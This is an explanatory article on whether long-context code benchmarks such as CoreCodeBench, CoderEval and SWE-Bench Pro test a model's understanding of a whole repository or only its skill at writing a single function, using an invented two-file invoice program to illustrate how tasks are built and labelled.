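# Do long-context code benchmarks measure comprehension of a codebase or only local implementation skill?

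## What these benchmarks test and why the result can be read in two ways

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to score and compare language models. In a long-context code benchmark, each problem comes with a large amount of existing source code, and the model must write, repair or explain some part of it. The code usually comes from a repository, which contains the source files, tests and documents that make up one software project. Files in a repository depend on one another, so a line in one file can determine what is correct in another.

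Code consists largely of functions, named pieces of program that take inputs and return a result. A function calls another when it hands over part of its work. The following invented program sends invoices, and it occupies two files:

```python
# billing/invoice.py
from billing.pricing import apply_discount

def send_invoice(customer, items):
    total = invoice_total(items, customer.discount)
    customer.email_bill(total)

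def invoice_total(items, percent):
    goods = sum(apply_discount(item.price, percent) for item in items)
    return goods + 500    # delivery charge
```

```python
# billing/pricing.py
# Project rule: every amount of money is a whole number of cents.

def apply_discount(amount, percent):
    return amount * (100 - percent) // 100
```

Here `send_invoice` calls `invoice_total`, which calls `apply_discount` once for each item. (The `//` operator divides and drops the fraction.) A call tree is a diagram of such calls, starting from an entry point such as a test. In this program the tree is a single chain of three functions. In real projects it branches, and one test may run dozens of functions in many files.

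Most benchmarks grade code with unit tests, which are short programs that run one piece of code on a chosen input and check the result. For two items priced at 1000 and 2500 cents, with a discount of 10%, `invoice_total` should return 900 + 2250 + 500 = 3650, and a unit test would check for that number. The usual headline score is AC@1 (many papers write pass@1), the share of problems for which the model's first answer passes every unit test.

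Language models process text in tokens, which average a few characters each. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) equates 100,000 tokens with about 75,000 words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the model's training data. A model can therefore draw on a codebase in two ways, by having the code in its window or by having trained on it. Windows have grown quickly. Anthropic expanded Claude's from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens in May 2023, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation now lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input.

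### From single functions to whole repositories

The first widely used benchmark of this kind needed almost no context. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short, handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. One of the easiest is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt. By 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 92.0% and GPT-4o 91.0%, according to *CoreCodeBench* (Fu, Guan and colleagues, 2025), and the test no longer distinguished between strong models. Researchers had meanwhile turned to repositories. In RepoBench, models had to complete the next line of a file using code from other files, with inputs of up to 8,000 tokens. SWE-bench followed with 2,294 real issues (bug reports and requests) from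 the code-hosting site GitHub, each paired with its codebase and tests, according to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026). Its inputs ran to about 50,000 tokens. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) then raised the limit to one million. Even recent scores on these benchmarks go out of date within months. On the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

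### Two readings of a good score

Suppose a model receives a repository of several hundred thousand tokens, writes the requested function, and passes every test. One reading is that the model worked out how the codebase fits together and used what it found. This is codebase comprehension, the ability to find, combine and apply facts from other parts of the repository. *RepoProbe* (2026) breaks it into steps, including identifying the relevant files, tracing relationships across files and reasoning over code that is far apart.

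On the other, more modest reading, the model may have written a correct function from its description and the lines around it, and the remaining hundreds of thousands of tokens made no difference. This is local implementation skill, which is nearly all that HumanEval measures, and it is useful but does not require a repository.

Benchmark designers often want to test both abilities at once. Fu and colleagues, for example, built their single-function problems to evaluate "long-context comprehension and local code implementation" together, and one pass rate covers both. But one ability may not predict the other. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that strong results on benchmarks of self-contained problems may fail to predict results on benchmarks that require navigating a codebase and understanding its dependencies. The same caution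 applies within a repository benchmark, since a problem taken from a large project can still be self-contained.

The difference between understanding a codebase and having only local implementation skill matters most for private code. A company's engineers set their own rules about units, error handling or which module may change a customer's record, and they often write those rules down once, in a file far from most of the functions that must follow them. A model with only local implementation skill will write a clean function that breaks the rule. The same model may succeed on a popular public project because the project's conventions were in its training data.

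Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* includes 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that belong to startups, and two 2025 models scored lower on these than on the public tasks. GPT-5 went from 23.1% on the public tasks to 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 17.8%. Newer models also scored lower on the private tasks, according to a copy of Scale's rankings that Morph, a vendor of coding tools, published in September 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the private one, and GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% and 43.4%. One would expect this drop from models that rely on local skill and familiar conventions, but it could also occur because the private tasks are harder or because the models remember some of the public code, even though Scale chose repositories whose licences discourage the use of their code in training.

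### One program, three tasks

How a benchmark poses its problem matters a lot. For example, the same two files in the invoice program can be used to make three versions of a task.

Version A removes the body of `apply_discount` and requires the model to write it. The description includes the rule that amounts are whole numbers of cents and the result rounds down. A test might check that 999 cents with a 10% discount gives 899. The description contains everything the model needs, so even if the benchmark added a million tokens of billing code, the task would still be a HumanEval problem with more text before it, and a pass would be evidence only of local implementation skill.

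Version B removes the body of `invoice_total`. The description specifies the discounted price of every item plus a $5 delivery charge, but doesn't mention that `apply_discount` returns cents. The function is one line of arithmetic and easier to write than many HumanEval problems, yet a model that works only from the description will probably add 5 where the program needs 500. For the order above, the program would then run without crashing but bill the customer 3155 cents ($31.55) instead of 3650 ($36.50). To get the total right, the model has to follow the import line to `pricing.py`, find that prices are in cents, and use that fact in a different file.

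Even in version B, an experienced model might guess the convention without opening the second file, because many real billing systems store money as cents. A stranger rule, such as storing amounts in tenths of a cent, would be much harder to guess. Whether a task needs the repository therefore depends partly on how predictable the repository is. The kinds of dependency that make a task need the repository also vary a good deal.

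Version C removes all three function bodies and asks for them in one answer, the multi-function format that CoreCodeBench builds from call trees. The model must keep the three functions consistent with each other and with code it did not write, such as the stored prices and `email_bill`. If it ignores the rule about cents and rounds to two decimal places, as one would with dollars, `apply_discount` returns 899.1 for the 999-cent item, and the tests fail even though the three functions agree with each other. Version C is more work than version B, but it may not require more reading. If the prompt includes both files with the comment about cents, the model can see the rule, and most of the added difficulty is in writing three functions without a mistake.

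### Two questions for any such benchmark

Versions A and B differ in one way that a pass rate doesn't show, so the first question is whether the model could have solved the task without the rest of the repository. Rando and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn GitHub discussions into multiple-choice questions about particular codebases, and found that general coding knowledge was enough to answer 64% of the generated questions. When they removed such questions from a trial set of about 60, Jamba 1.5's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 62.3%. For the final benchmark, they also discarded every question that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code. This filter is sensible, but it removes only what GPT-4 knew, so a model with later training data may need the repository less.

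Training data also complicates the question. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* concerns a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had validated. OpenAI found that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they had extra information that helped them pass tests with unstated requirements. In the invoice program, a model that had trained on the billing code would add 500 without reading `pricing.py`, and its answer to version B would look like comprehension. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) addresses the related confusion between understanding code and remembering its documentation. It tests models under three conditions, with 528 tasks whose answers follow from the code and 100 that depend on the documentation.

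The second question is whether a failure came from reading the codebase or from writing the code. A model may fail version B because it missed that amounts are in cents, or because it handled the cents correctly but added the delivery charge once per item instead of once per order. Both answers fail the same test and lower AC@1 by the same amount, although the first calls for better use of context and the second for better coding. Version C has more possible causes of failure, because an error in any of its three functions can make the whole answer fail.

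One remedy is to score the two abilities on separate tasks. Rando and colleagues did so, and at one million tokens GPT-4.1 answered 80% of the comprehension questions correctly but repaired only 2% of the bugs. These scores are not on the same scale, because a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, whereas a random patch almost never passes. The repositories also differed, and picking the right option takes less precise knowledge of the code than editing it. The scores therefore do not establish that the model could read the code but not write it. Length alone does not explain the poor repairs, since GPT-4.1 fixed just 1% of the bugs at 32,000 tokens.

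Newer benchmarks keep the separation. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* has separate leaderboards for answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and restructuring code. On the codebase questions, Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 63.17, Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.95 and GPT-6 Astra at 59.14, with margins of about five points either way, so the three are hard to tell apart. *RECUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) tests code writing. It blanks out the functions of a file and asks the model to rebuild it from the rest of the project, something like version B at the scale of a whole file. More than half of the target files have no documentation, so the model must infer what the code should do from the files that use it. GPT-5 passed every test on 37.57% of the files. This design answers the first question fairly firmly, but the second remains open when a model fails a file.

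Sometimes a model fails because the task is broken, not because it lacks either ability. In 2026, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. Its automated pipeline marked 27.4% of them as broken, and its human reviewers marked 34.1%. Some tests required implementation details that the prompt never mentioned, and some prompts left out requirements that no one could reasonably infer. The auditors distinguished these defects from ordinary ambiguity, which a programmer can often resolve by studying nearby code and the repository's conventions. Version B is fair by this standard because the rule about cents is in `pricing.py`. If only the engineer who wrote the test knew the rule, the task would be broken.

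## How to tell whether a task needs the rest of the repository

Benchmark builders usually try to determine in advance whether a task needs the rest of the repository, and label it accordingly. They start from the reference solution, the version of the function written by the project's own developers, and list everything it uses from outside itself. Then they check whether each item comes from the same class (a class bundles functions with the data they work on), elsewhere in the same file, another file in the repository, or an outside library. Some functions use nothing beyond the basic features of the language.

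In the invoice program, `apply_discount` contains only arithmetic and would be labeled "self-contained". `send_invoice` calls `invoice_total`, which is a few lines below it in the same file. `invoice_total` calls `apply_discount` in `pricing.py`, so it has a cross-file dependency, meaning that it uses something defined in another file of the same repository. When a function has several kinds of dependency, benchmark builders usually label it by the most distant one.

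### The categories in use

*CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts 230 Python and 230 Java functions from open-source projects into six levels by the code they depend on, a scheme that later work has often borrowed. Functions at the first level need only the language's built-in features. The second level adds the standard library, and the third adds public libraries that the user must install. The fourth, fifth and sixth add code from the same class, the same file and other files of the project. Each function uses something from its own level and nothing from a higher one.

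The paper shows the split as a chart, but its pass rates are consistent with 35 self-contained Python functions, 28 that need the standard library, 21 a public library, 55 the same class, 68 the same file and 23 another file. On these counts, only 10% of the Python tasks have a cross-file dependency. The selection rules may be one reason, because Yu and colleagues kept only functions with fewer than ten references to outside code, arguing that a benchmark should not include functions too hard for every model. The Java half is more lopsided, with just 1 and 5 tasks in two of its levels. This is partly why Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used only the Python half in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*.

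To get closer to the mix in ordinary projects, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed about a million functions from 500 real Python repositories and chose 1,874 tasks in similar proportions for *DevEval*. In this benchmark, 27% of the functions are standalone and 73% use code from the repository. Of the dependencies, 38% point to the same class, 32% to the same file and 30% to another file. Because a task has 3.41 dependencies on average, these figures do not give the share of tasks that cross a file boundary. Li and colleagues call a function standalone even if it needs a public library, but Yu and colleagues do not.

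*Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 popular projects. The paper sorts them into self-contained, file-level and repository-level tasks, and more than 58% fall into the last two groups.

The scores first reported on these benchmarks are out of date. On CoderEval's Python tasks, the 2023 version of ChatGPT had a pass@1 of 52.29% on self-contained functions and 9.57% on functions that use another file. GPT-4 reached 53.04% on DevEval with the rest of the target's file in its prompt, and Liang and colleagues report at most 25% on REPOCOD's repository-level tasks. In *POLYCODEEVAL* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested newer models on 2,324 functions from 58 repositories in five languages. GPT-5.4 wrote 71.7% of them correctly with a method that searches the repository for related code and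 adds it to the prompt.

*YABLoCo* (Valeev, Garaev and colleagues, 2025) extends the scheme to C and C++ and to much larger projects. Its 215 functions, each 2 to 15 lines long, come from LLVM (tools for building compilers), Bullet (a physics engine), OpenSSL (security software) and Redis (a database). The paper gives the size of these repositories as 400,000 to 2 million lines, although its own count for LLVM, across all file types, is 29.6 million. The benchmark includes up to 12 functions per category from each repository, so the nearly even split doesn't show how common each category is in practice. The scores below are pass@10, the share of functions for which at least one of ten answers passes the tests.

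| What the function calls | Functions | GPT-4, no repository code | DeepSeek-Coder 33B, no repository code | DeepSeek-Coder 33B, with the called functions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside itself | 48 | 32.56% | 24.44% | 20.93% |
| Standard library | 35 | 33.33% | 34.29% | 36.36% |
| Same file | 46 | 30.43% | 19.15% | 41.30% |
| Same package (a group of related files) | 48 | 34.55% | 21.43% | 40.00% |
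| Elsewhere in the project | 38 | 18.92% | 15.00% | 41.67% |

These models are old too, but their scores still help show whether the label measures how much a task needs the repository. If it did, GPT-4's scores should fall steadily down the table, because it saw no repository code. Instead they stay between 30% and 35% for four categories and drop only in the last, by roughly five functions. DeepSeek-Coder gained most in the last category when Valeev and colleagues showed it the functions that the reference solution calls, which suggests that the label carries some information. However, the prompt also revealed which functions to call.

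The functions in the first row are short and call nothing, yet GPT-4 failed two thirds of them in ten attempts. A likely cause is that Valeev and colleagues used the developers' original comments as descriptions, and some of those are as terse as "Set peer sigalg based key type".

### How builders work out the label

Most of these labels come from static analysis, which examines source code without running it. Yu and colleagues compiled lists of the built-in names and libraries of each language version. They then parsed the file around the target function to find what it defines, and matched every outside name in the function to a type, a variable or a function call. Valeev and colleagues recorded only calls. They used a clang-based tool to build a call graph of each repository, and LLVM's graph has 175,001 functions and 571,883 calls. Li and colleagues had 13 developers mark the dependencies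 of each reference solution by hand. The developers recorded full paths because many functions in a project share a name.

Static analysis covers every line, but it has trouble with links that exist only when the program runs. In the invoice program, `send_invoice` calls `customer.email_bill`, and nothing in the two files shows which class `customer` belongs to. An analyser that cannot resolve the call may leave it out and label `send_invoice` "same file", although `email_bill` is in neither file. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the parser that scores their models' answers. They compared it with human annotators on 50 programs and found that the average score changed by only 0.16. A small change in the average can still hide errors that matter here, because one missed call is enough to change a task's label.

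Static analysis can also overstate how much a task depends on other files. If a function calls code in another file only to handle a rare error, and no test triggers that error, static analysis would label the task "cross-file", but a solution without the error handling would still pass.

The alternative is to trace a test run, recording which functions execute. A trace would show exactly which `email_bill` ran, but it covers only the code the tests reach. If the one test for `invoice_total` uses an empty order, the function returns 500 without calling `apply_discount`, and the trace shows no cross-file dependency. Such gaps are common in real projects. When Yang and colleagues checked the test suites of their 58 repositories, only 27 ran more than 85% of the lines, and the Java projects averaged 31.3%. Tracing the original tests would have mislabelled some functions and produced no trace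 at all for others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write more tests until every repository passed 85%.

Neither method picks up a fact that is not code. The rule that every amount is a whole number of cents is in a comment in `pricing.py`, so it would not appear in a call graph or a trace.

People can judge more directly whether a task needs context. Valeev and colleagues asked three programmers whether each function's comment was enough to write its body, with the options "yes", "yes, but more context is required" and "no". They used the answers only to discard the 25 of 240 candidates that received at least two "no" votes, and based the published categories on the call graph.

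### Tasks that leave the requirement in other files

Labels based on dependencies suit tasks where the prompt describes what the function should do and the repository contains the code it depends on. In some newer benchmarks, the description is missing or incomplete, and the model must infer the code's purpose from other files.

In ReCUBE, a benchmark by Hong and colleagues, a model rebuilds a file whose import lines and function bodies have been removed. Names, parameters and any descriptions inside the code remain, but without the imports the model cannot see which files the original relied on. The model also gets the other source files, the documentation and the list of required packages, about 71,000 tokens on average. The 366 files to rebuild come from 20 repositories created after January 2025.

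Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the 10,785 tests after examining how the other files use each target. Of these, 58.7% are external tests, which use the file as the rest of the project would, and the others check its internal workings. With everything in one prompt, Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest of the eight models, passed all the tests for 18.66% of the files, about half of GPT-5's share. Every model did better on the internal tests than on the external ones, by 9.55 points on average. GPT-5 passed all the internal tests for 45.65% of the files and all the external ones for 35.37%.

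We would expect this gap if models write sensible code but miss what other files require of it. Part of the gap may arise only because there are more external tests, and a longer list is harder to pass in full. When a file earns partial credit for each test it passes, GPT-5's gap shrinks from about 10 points to 6.5.

*Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to one function and the code that calls it. Its benchmark, CallerEval, has 263 Python functions. For each one, the model normally sees the signature (the function's name and parameters), one real caller and a short description. The tests check what the callers rely on. Three researchers grouped each function's callers by how they use its result, then wrote up to five test scenarios, supporting every check with evidence from a caller or the documentation.

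One example from Liu and colleagues is `split_fd`, from a program that manages network connections. According to its description, the function splits a file descriptor (a number that stands for an open file or connection) into "read and write ends". The caller uses the first returned value as the number and keeps the second as the original object. A model that followed the description returned the wrong pair, but their own model, CallerGen, returned the pair the caller needed.

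CallerGen is a small model trained on functions paired with their callers. The table shows pass@1 on CallerEval for its largest version, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and for two larger models.

| What the model saw | GPT-5.2-Codex | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | CallerGen 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 19.05% | 9.51% | 9.51% |
| Signature and caller | 21.33% | 14.30% | 16.88% |
| Signature and description | 24.55% | 17.11% | 13.92% |
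| All three | 32.55% | 20.99% | 22.81% |

Adding the caller raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score by 8 points when there was a description and by only about 2 when there was none, so the caller seems to help mainly by correcting or completing the description. CallerGen overtook a model 64 times its size on the same information, which suggests that the models differed in how well they used the caller. Liu and colleagues also tried giving CallerGen only parts of the caller. It scored 17.90% with only the line containing the call, 19.13% with that line and the lines that use the result, and 11.86% with unrelated code of the same length.

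A function in CallerEval has 4.22 callers on average, and the tests cover the needs of all of them, so a model that sees one caller may fail on a requirement that is visible only in another. Liu and colleagues searched for callers of CoderEval's 230 Python functions and found none for 66. Some may be missing because nine of the 43 repositories were no longer reliably available, and other functions may exist for outside programs to call.

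### A cross-file call that needs no reading

The main weakness of dependency labels is that a task can call a function in another file without requiring the model to read that file, because the function's name and signature show what it does. Versions A and B of the invoice task illustrate this error and the opposite one, in which a task has no labelled dependency but still requires the model to read another file.

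Version A removes `apply_discount`, which calls nothing, so the task is labeled "self-contained". That label is correct as long as the description includes the rule about whole cents. If the builder deletes the rule, the label stays the same, but the model has to learn about rounding from the comment at the top of the file or the code that uses the result.

Version B removes `invoice_total`. It is labeled "another file" because the reference solution calls `apply_discount`, which is defined in `pricing.py`. The import line is still at the top of `invoice.py`, so a model can guess from the function's name that it takes a price and a percentage and returns the reduced price. The model needs to read `pricing.py` only to learn the unit.

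The label doesn't reflect what a model needs to find out from the repository. If the description gives the delivery charge as 500 cents, a model can pass without opening `pricing.py`, but the label is still "another file". If the developers had instead written the discount arithmetic inside `invoice_total`, the label would change to "self-contained", but a model with the original description would still need to find out that prices are in cents.

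Models guess this way in the benchmarks themselves. In Li and colleagues' experiments without any repository code, GPT-4 still named 16.85% of the dependencies and solved 11.04% of the tasks that use repository code. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to naming habits, since a function that sends a request to the server is likely to be named `send_request()`. Halim and colleagues, who also gave their models only a signature and a description, quote a reasoning trace in which Qwen3-14B infers from the name `update_last_applied_manifest_dict_from_resp` that the function "probably takes a dict and updates it with the response".

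Stronger models can probably guess more solutions without reading the rest of the repository. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 19.05% of CallerEval from the signature alone, although Liu and colleagues built the benchmark around information in the callers. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 wrote 48.8% of their functions correctly without searching the repository, using a prompt with the signature, a description and some interface details. Memory of public code may account for part of both figures. The tasks differ too much to show a trend, but the number that require reading the repository probably falls as models improve, while a label that a builder computed in 2023 stays the same.

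A dependency label therefore shows where a solver might have to look. To test whether a task requires the rest of the repository, a benchmark builder can remove it and see which models still pass. REPOCOD's figure of 58% describes how its reference solutions use other code. Without such a test, the share of tasks in which a model must read that code could be lower or higher.

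## How multi-function problems are built from a call tree

To build CoreCodeBench, Fu and colleagues ran each project's tests, recorded which functions call which, removed pieces of the code that the tests reached, and asked models to write the missing code. They released the paper in July 2025 and published a revised version at ACL in July 2026. The revised version, which supplies the figures below, describes 1,524 problems from 12 Python repositories. Of these, 1,104 ask for one function or a block inside it, and 420 ask for several functions that call one another.

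### From a test run to a call tree

The repositories come from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Each had to be actively maintained and have more than 5,000 lines of code, and more than 15% of its files had to be test files. That percentage doesn't measure how many lines the tests run. The smallest repository, RDT, has 7,265 lines, and the largest, the machine-learning library Transformers, has 971,687.

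Claude 3.5 read each repository's file tree and matched source folders to test folders. A rule-based step then paired individual files, and Fu and colleagues ran the test files to confirm that they worked. During these runs, a tracing tool recorded every function call, and these records form the project's call tree. The tree leaves out code that the tests never ran.

### Removing code and checking that it mattered

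Claude 3.7 Sonnet then received each function divided into blocks, such as loops or conditionals, and picked the blocks that contain the function's main logic. The instructions excluded functions that only set up or return values. Blocks had to be at least 10 lines long, and the default was 30 to 50 lines, but the average solution to a published Development problem has 17.

Fu and colleagues replaced the chosen block with a placeholder and ran the tests again. If the tests still passed, they discarded the function. They also inspected 50 of the chosen blocks by hand and judged all of them essential.

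This check shows that the tests depend on the block, but the tests may still accept a subtly wrong replacement. Suppose the test for the invoice program uses the order from earlier, which comes to 3650 cents. A model that rounds to two decimal places instead of whole cents would produce 3650.0, which Python treats as equal to 3650, so the test would pass. The mistake would show only with a price, such as 999 cents, that leaves a fraction of a cent before rounding. To check for such mistakes, two engineers compared ten passing answers with the original code and found all ten equivalent, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

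### Three ways to pose the same block

The benchmark poses its problems in three forms, which differ in what the model receives in place of the correct code.

In a development problem (511 of the single-function problems), the model receives a written description of the function. GPT-4o drafted the description under four headings (purpose, logic, exceptions and variables), Claude 3.5 Sonnet criticised the draft, and GPT-4o revised it. In a bug-fixing problem (315), the model receives a faulty version of the function, the unit tests and the error messages. To make the faults realistic, a strong model designed a logical error and a weaker one wrote the faulty code. In a test-driven development problem (278), the block is missing and the unit tests are the specification.

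The descriptions are detailed. One example in the paper, for a function that tracks progress through a phrase, lists the steps as increasing `self.fulfilled_idx` by 1, setting `stepped = True`, and checking whether the index equals `self.seqlen - 1`. Writing the block from this description is close to translating it into Python. The guidelines for human annotators encouraged such detail by requiring each description to name the helper functions that the solution needs. The annotators checked 360 descriptions and approved 78.55%.

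To check whether using GPT-4o to write the descriptions affected the results, Fu and colleagues had four models write descriptions and tested four models on each set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.82 with GPT-4o's descriptions and 0.39 with its own, which were more concise. The same switch lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.55 to 0.34. The ranking of the four tested models never changed, but if a shorter description of the same code can halve a model's score, the description probably supplies a large part of the answer.

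In the invoice program, this way of writing descriptions would remove the difficulty from version B, whose description didn't mention cents. GPT-4o would write the new description from the finished code, so it would include instructions to call `apply_discount` on each price, add up the results and add 500. The model would no longer need `pricing.py`. The other two forms also reveal the number. If a visible test expects 3650 for the order above and the discounted prices come to 3150, the missing charge must be 500.

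### The sampling rule

For a multi-function problem, Fu and colleagues take a connected piece of the call tree and remove code from every function in it. Two settings limit the size of the piece. Task quantity (ν) is the largest number of functions it may contain, and dependency depth (d) is the largest number of levels it may span. If G is the whole call tree and V(G′) is the set of functions in the sampled piece G′, the rule is:

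- G′ is a connected part of G
- |V(G′)| ≤ ν
- depth(G′) ≤ d

The standard setting is ν = 6 functions and a call depth of d = 3. Fu and colleagues chose this depth to match the usual call depth in real software. The separate Difficult set of 91 problems keeps d = 3 but has no upper limit on the number of functions and requires at least three. The paper's appendix says that a problem has exactly ν functions, but the main text says "at most" ν. Only "at most" is consistent with the published averages of two to about four functions.

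When a sampled piece's top function runs, the trace must also reach every function at the bottom of the piece, so that every missing function is relevant to the tests.

Each type of problem also restricts which functions the piece may contain. Each of the 167 multi-function Development problems needs at least one function with a written description, and each of the 152 test-driven ones needs at least one function that the tests specify. The 10 bug-fixing problems contain only faulty functions, on the grounds that programmers rarely fix old code and write new features in the same session.

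In the Development and test-driven problems, some of the remaining functions may be "empty-function" nodes. These keep only their signature, so the model has to work out what they should do. But the paper's examples also keep the short description that the developers wrote under the signature. The trace must pass through every empty function, so the model cannot skip any of them.

The invoice functions are shorter than the pipeline's 10-line minimum, but they still show how the rule works. If we ignore `email_bill` and a test calls `send_invoice` with two items, the trace gives the chain of three functions.

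| Functions removed | Levels | Standard (ν = 6, d = 3) | With d = 2 | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_invoice`, `invoice_total` | 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Too few functions |
| `invoice_total`, `apply_discount` | 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Too few functions |
| All three | 3 | Allowed | Too deep | Allowed |
| `send_invoice`, `apply_discount` | – | Not connected | Not connected | Not connected |

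The last pair fails because neither function calls the other directly. If the only test used an empty order, `apply_discount` would never run, and every piece that includes it would fail the trace check.

The row with all three functions is version C. In one possible form of it, `invoice_total` has a description and `apply_discount` is an empty function. The model would see the name `apply_discount` and its two parameters. The multi-function prompts are organised by function, so the comment about whole cents, which is outside any function, could easily be missing. The model would then have to guess how to round, and the trace check would not reveal the problem.

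The table also shows that the Difficult setting, which raises ν while d stays at 3, makes problems wider but not deeper. A single chain of three levels holds only three functions, so a problem with more functions has to branch, with one function calling several others. Difficult problems are not much larger either, averaging 4.75 functions and about 66 lines of solution, compared with 4.07 functions and 67 lines for the standard test-driven problems.

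Guan's data card for these problems, *CoreCodeBench-Multi*, lists the source file of every function in each problem. Anyone could use it to count the problems that span more than one file. Neither ν nor d controls whether a problem does, so a piece with three levels may lie entirely within one file.

### The information-gain filter

Before accepting a Development problem, Fu and colleagues tested whether its description was useful. They measured this with AC Rate, the share of previously failing tests that the model's answer makes pass. For example, if 8 of a function's 20 tests pass while the block is missing and 17 pass after the model fills it in, the AC Rate is (17 − 8) / (20 − 8) = 75%.

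Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Doubao-pro-4k and Qwen-plus) attempted each problem twice, once with the description and once with only the surrounding code. The information gain is the difference between their average scores:

IG = AC Rate with the description − AC Rate without it

Fu and colleagues kept a problem if a description of the missing block raised the four models' average score, or if the average was zero both with and without the description, in which case they assumed the problem was hard. This left 48.56% of the candidates. In the rest, the models made some of the failing tests pass without the description, and adding it did not improve their average.

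Among newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 92.52% of the discarded problems on the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 92.53%. By comparison, the later Gemini 3 Pro solved 67.24% of the Development problems that passed the filter. Fu and colleagues conclude that the discarded problems cannot separate strong models from weak ones. The high scores also make it unlikely that most of the discarded descriptions were misleading. More likely, the models could work out the block from nearby code or had memorized it.

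A model can often infer much of a missing block from nearby code, for example when the function sets `stepped`, `completed` and `reset` to false before the block and returns all three after it.

Memorization is also plausible, because the 12 projects were all public by mid-2024. *E2E-SWE* (2026) measures how much code current models can reproduce. Its 186 tasks ask a model to write a whole public project from a specification, and the paper compares every 12-token sequence in the result with the original code. More than half of the sequences matched the original on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5 and on 25 for Claude Opus 5, but eight of the 13 models never reached that level. For the three models with the most overlap, success on those tasks was between 0.6 points lower and 9.6 points higher than on the rest, so remembering the code helped less than one might expect. Choosing recent projects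 is only a partial remedy, because new repositories often contain older code. *BenchChecker* (2026) found strong signs of memorization for about 15% of the repositories in a late-2023 edition of RepoBench, even though those repositories were created after the tested models' reported training cutoffs.

Fu and colleagues argue that their changes to the code prevent models from recalling the solution. This is more convincing for bug fixing, where the model sees altered code, than for Development. In a Development problem the original block is still a correct answer, and the unchanged lines around it are a strong cue for a model that trained on the file. The filter will have removed some remembered problems, since a model that remembers the code doesn't need a description. But it will have removed only those that the four older models remembered.

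The filter removes problems that models can solve from the surrounding code, but working out a missing block from its surroundings is a form of comprehension. In the invoice program, a model could probably write `apply_discount` from its name and the comment about cents, without the description, so the filter would discard that problem. It would keep `invoice_total`, because only the description mentions the delivery charge of 500. The filter therefore favours problems whose descriptions contain the essential fact, and those depend heavily on local implementation skill.

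*CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a filter with the opposite aim. It asked models to complete a line that uses code from another file. Ding and colleagues gave each problem to a small model, StarCoderBase-1B, with only the current file, and removed the ones it completed exactly. This kept problems the small model could not solve without the other files, whereas CoreCodeBench usually keeps a problem because models do better with its description. The filter removed fewer than 10% of the problems, but a model with one billion parameters is a weak filter, and a current model would probably complete many more.

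### What the model is shown

A single-function Development prompt contains the missing block's description and the code around it. In the paper's example, that code is the rest of the file, with 168 more lines before the excerpt and 321 after it. Bug-fixing and test-driven prompts add the unit tests. None of the three templates has a place for other source files. If `invoice_total` were such a problem, the prompt would include `invoice.py` but not `pricing.py`, so the model could not follow the import. Any fact from another file has to come from the description, the tests, a function's name or the model's memory of the project.

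Multi-function prompts contain the functions to complete, each with an identifying label, and a section of "related code" that is used when calling them. Test-driven prompts add the tests, and bug-fixing prompts add the tests and a summary of the failed run. The model returns all the functions in one answer, and a program inserts them into the repository and runs the tests. The model must combine code from several functions and keep its own functions consistent, which goes beyond what a HumanEval problem requires. But Fu and colleagues have already picked out the relevant code, so the model doesn't have to search for it.

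The prompts are also short. The longest in the paper's length analysis have about 17,500 tokens, while those in the file-rebuilding tasks of Hong and colleagues average 71,000. CrossCodeEval's Python prompts average about ten tokens per line, and at that rate 17,500 tokens would be 1,750 lines, or about 0.2% of Transformers.

Within this range, prompt length has little to do with the score. Fu and colleagues measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 (longer prompts always score lower) to 1 (longer prompts always score higher), with values near 0 meaning no consistent pattern. They found values of 0.109 for AC@1 and 0.153 for AC Rate, so longer prompts were, if anything, slightly easier. This is good evidence that CoreCodeBench's difficulty does not come from the amount of text, but it does not show how the same models would handle 200,000 tokens.

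In 2025, Fu and colleagues presented the benchmark's single-function problems as a test of long-context comprehension as well as local skill. In the 2026 version, they wrote that the benchmark concerns "reasoning depth, not just the ability to process long contexts", though they still attributed the low scores on the Difficult set partly to "long-range context management". The 2026 account fits the prompts better, because a few thousand tokens of preselected code is a short input by current standards, and the descriptions in the prompts supply much of what a model would otherwise have to learn from the repository.

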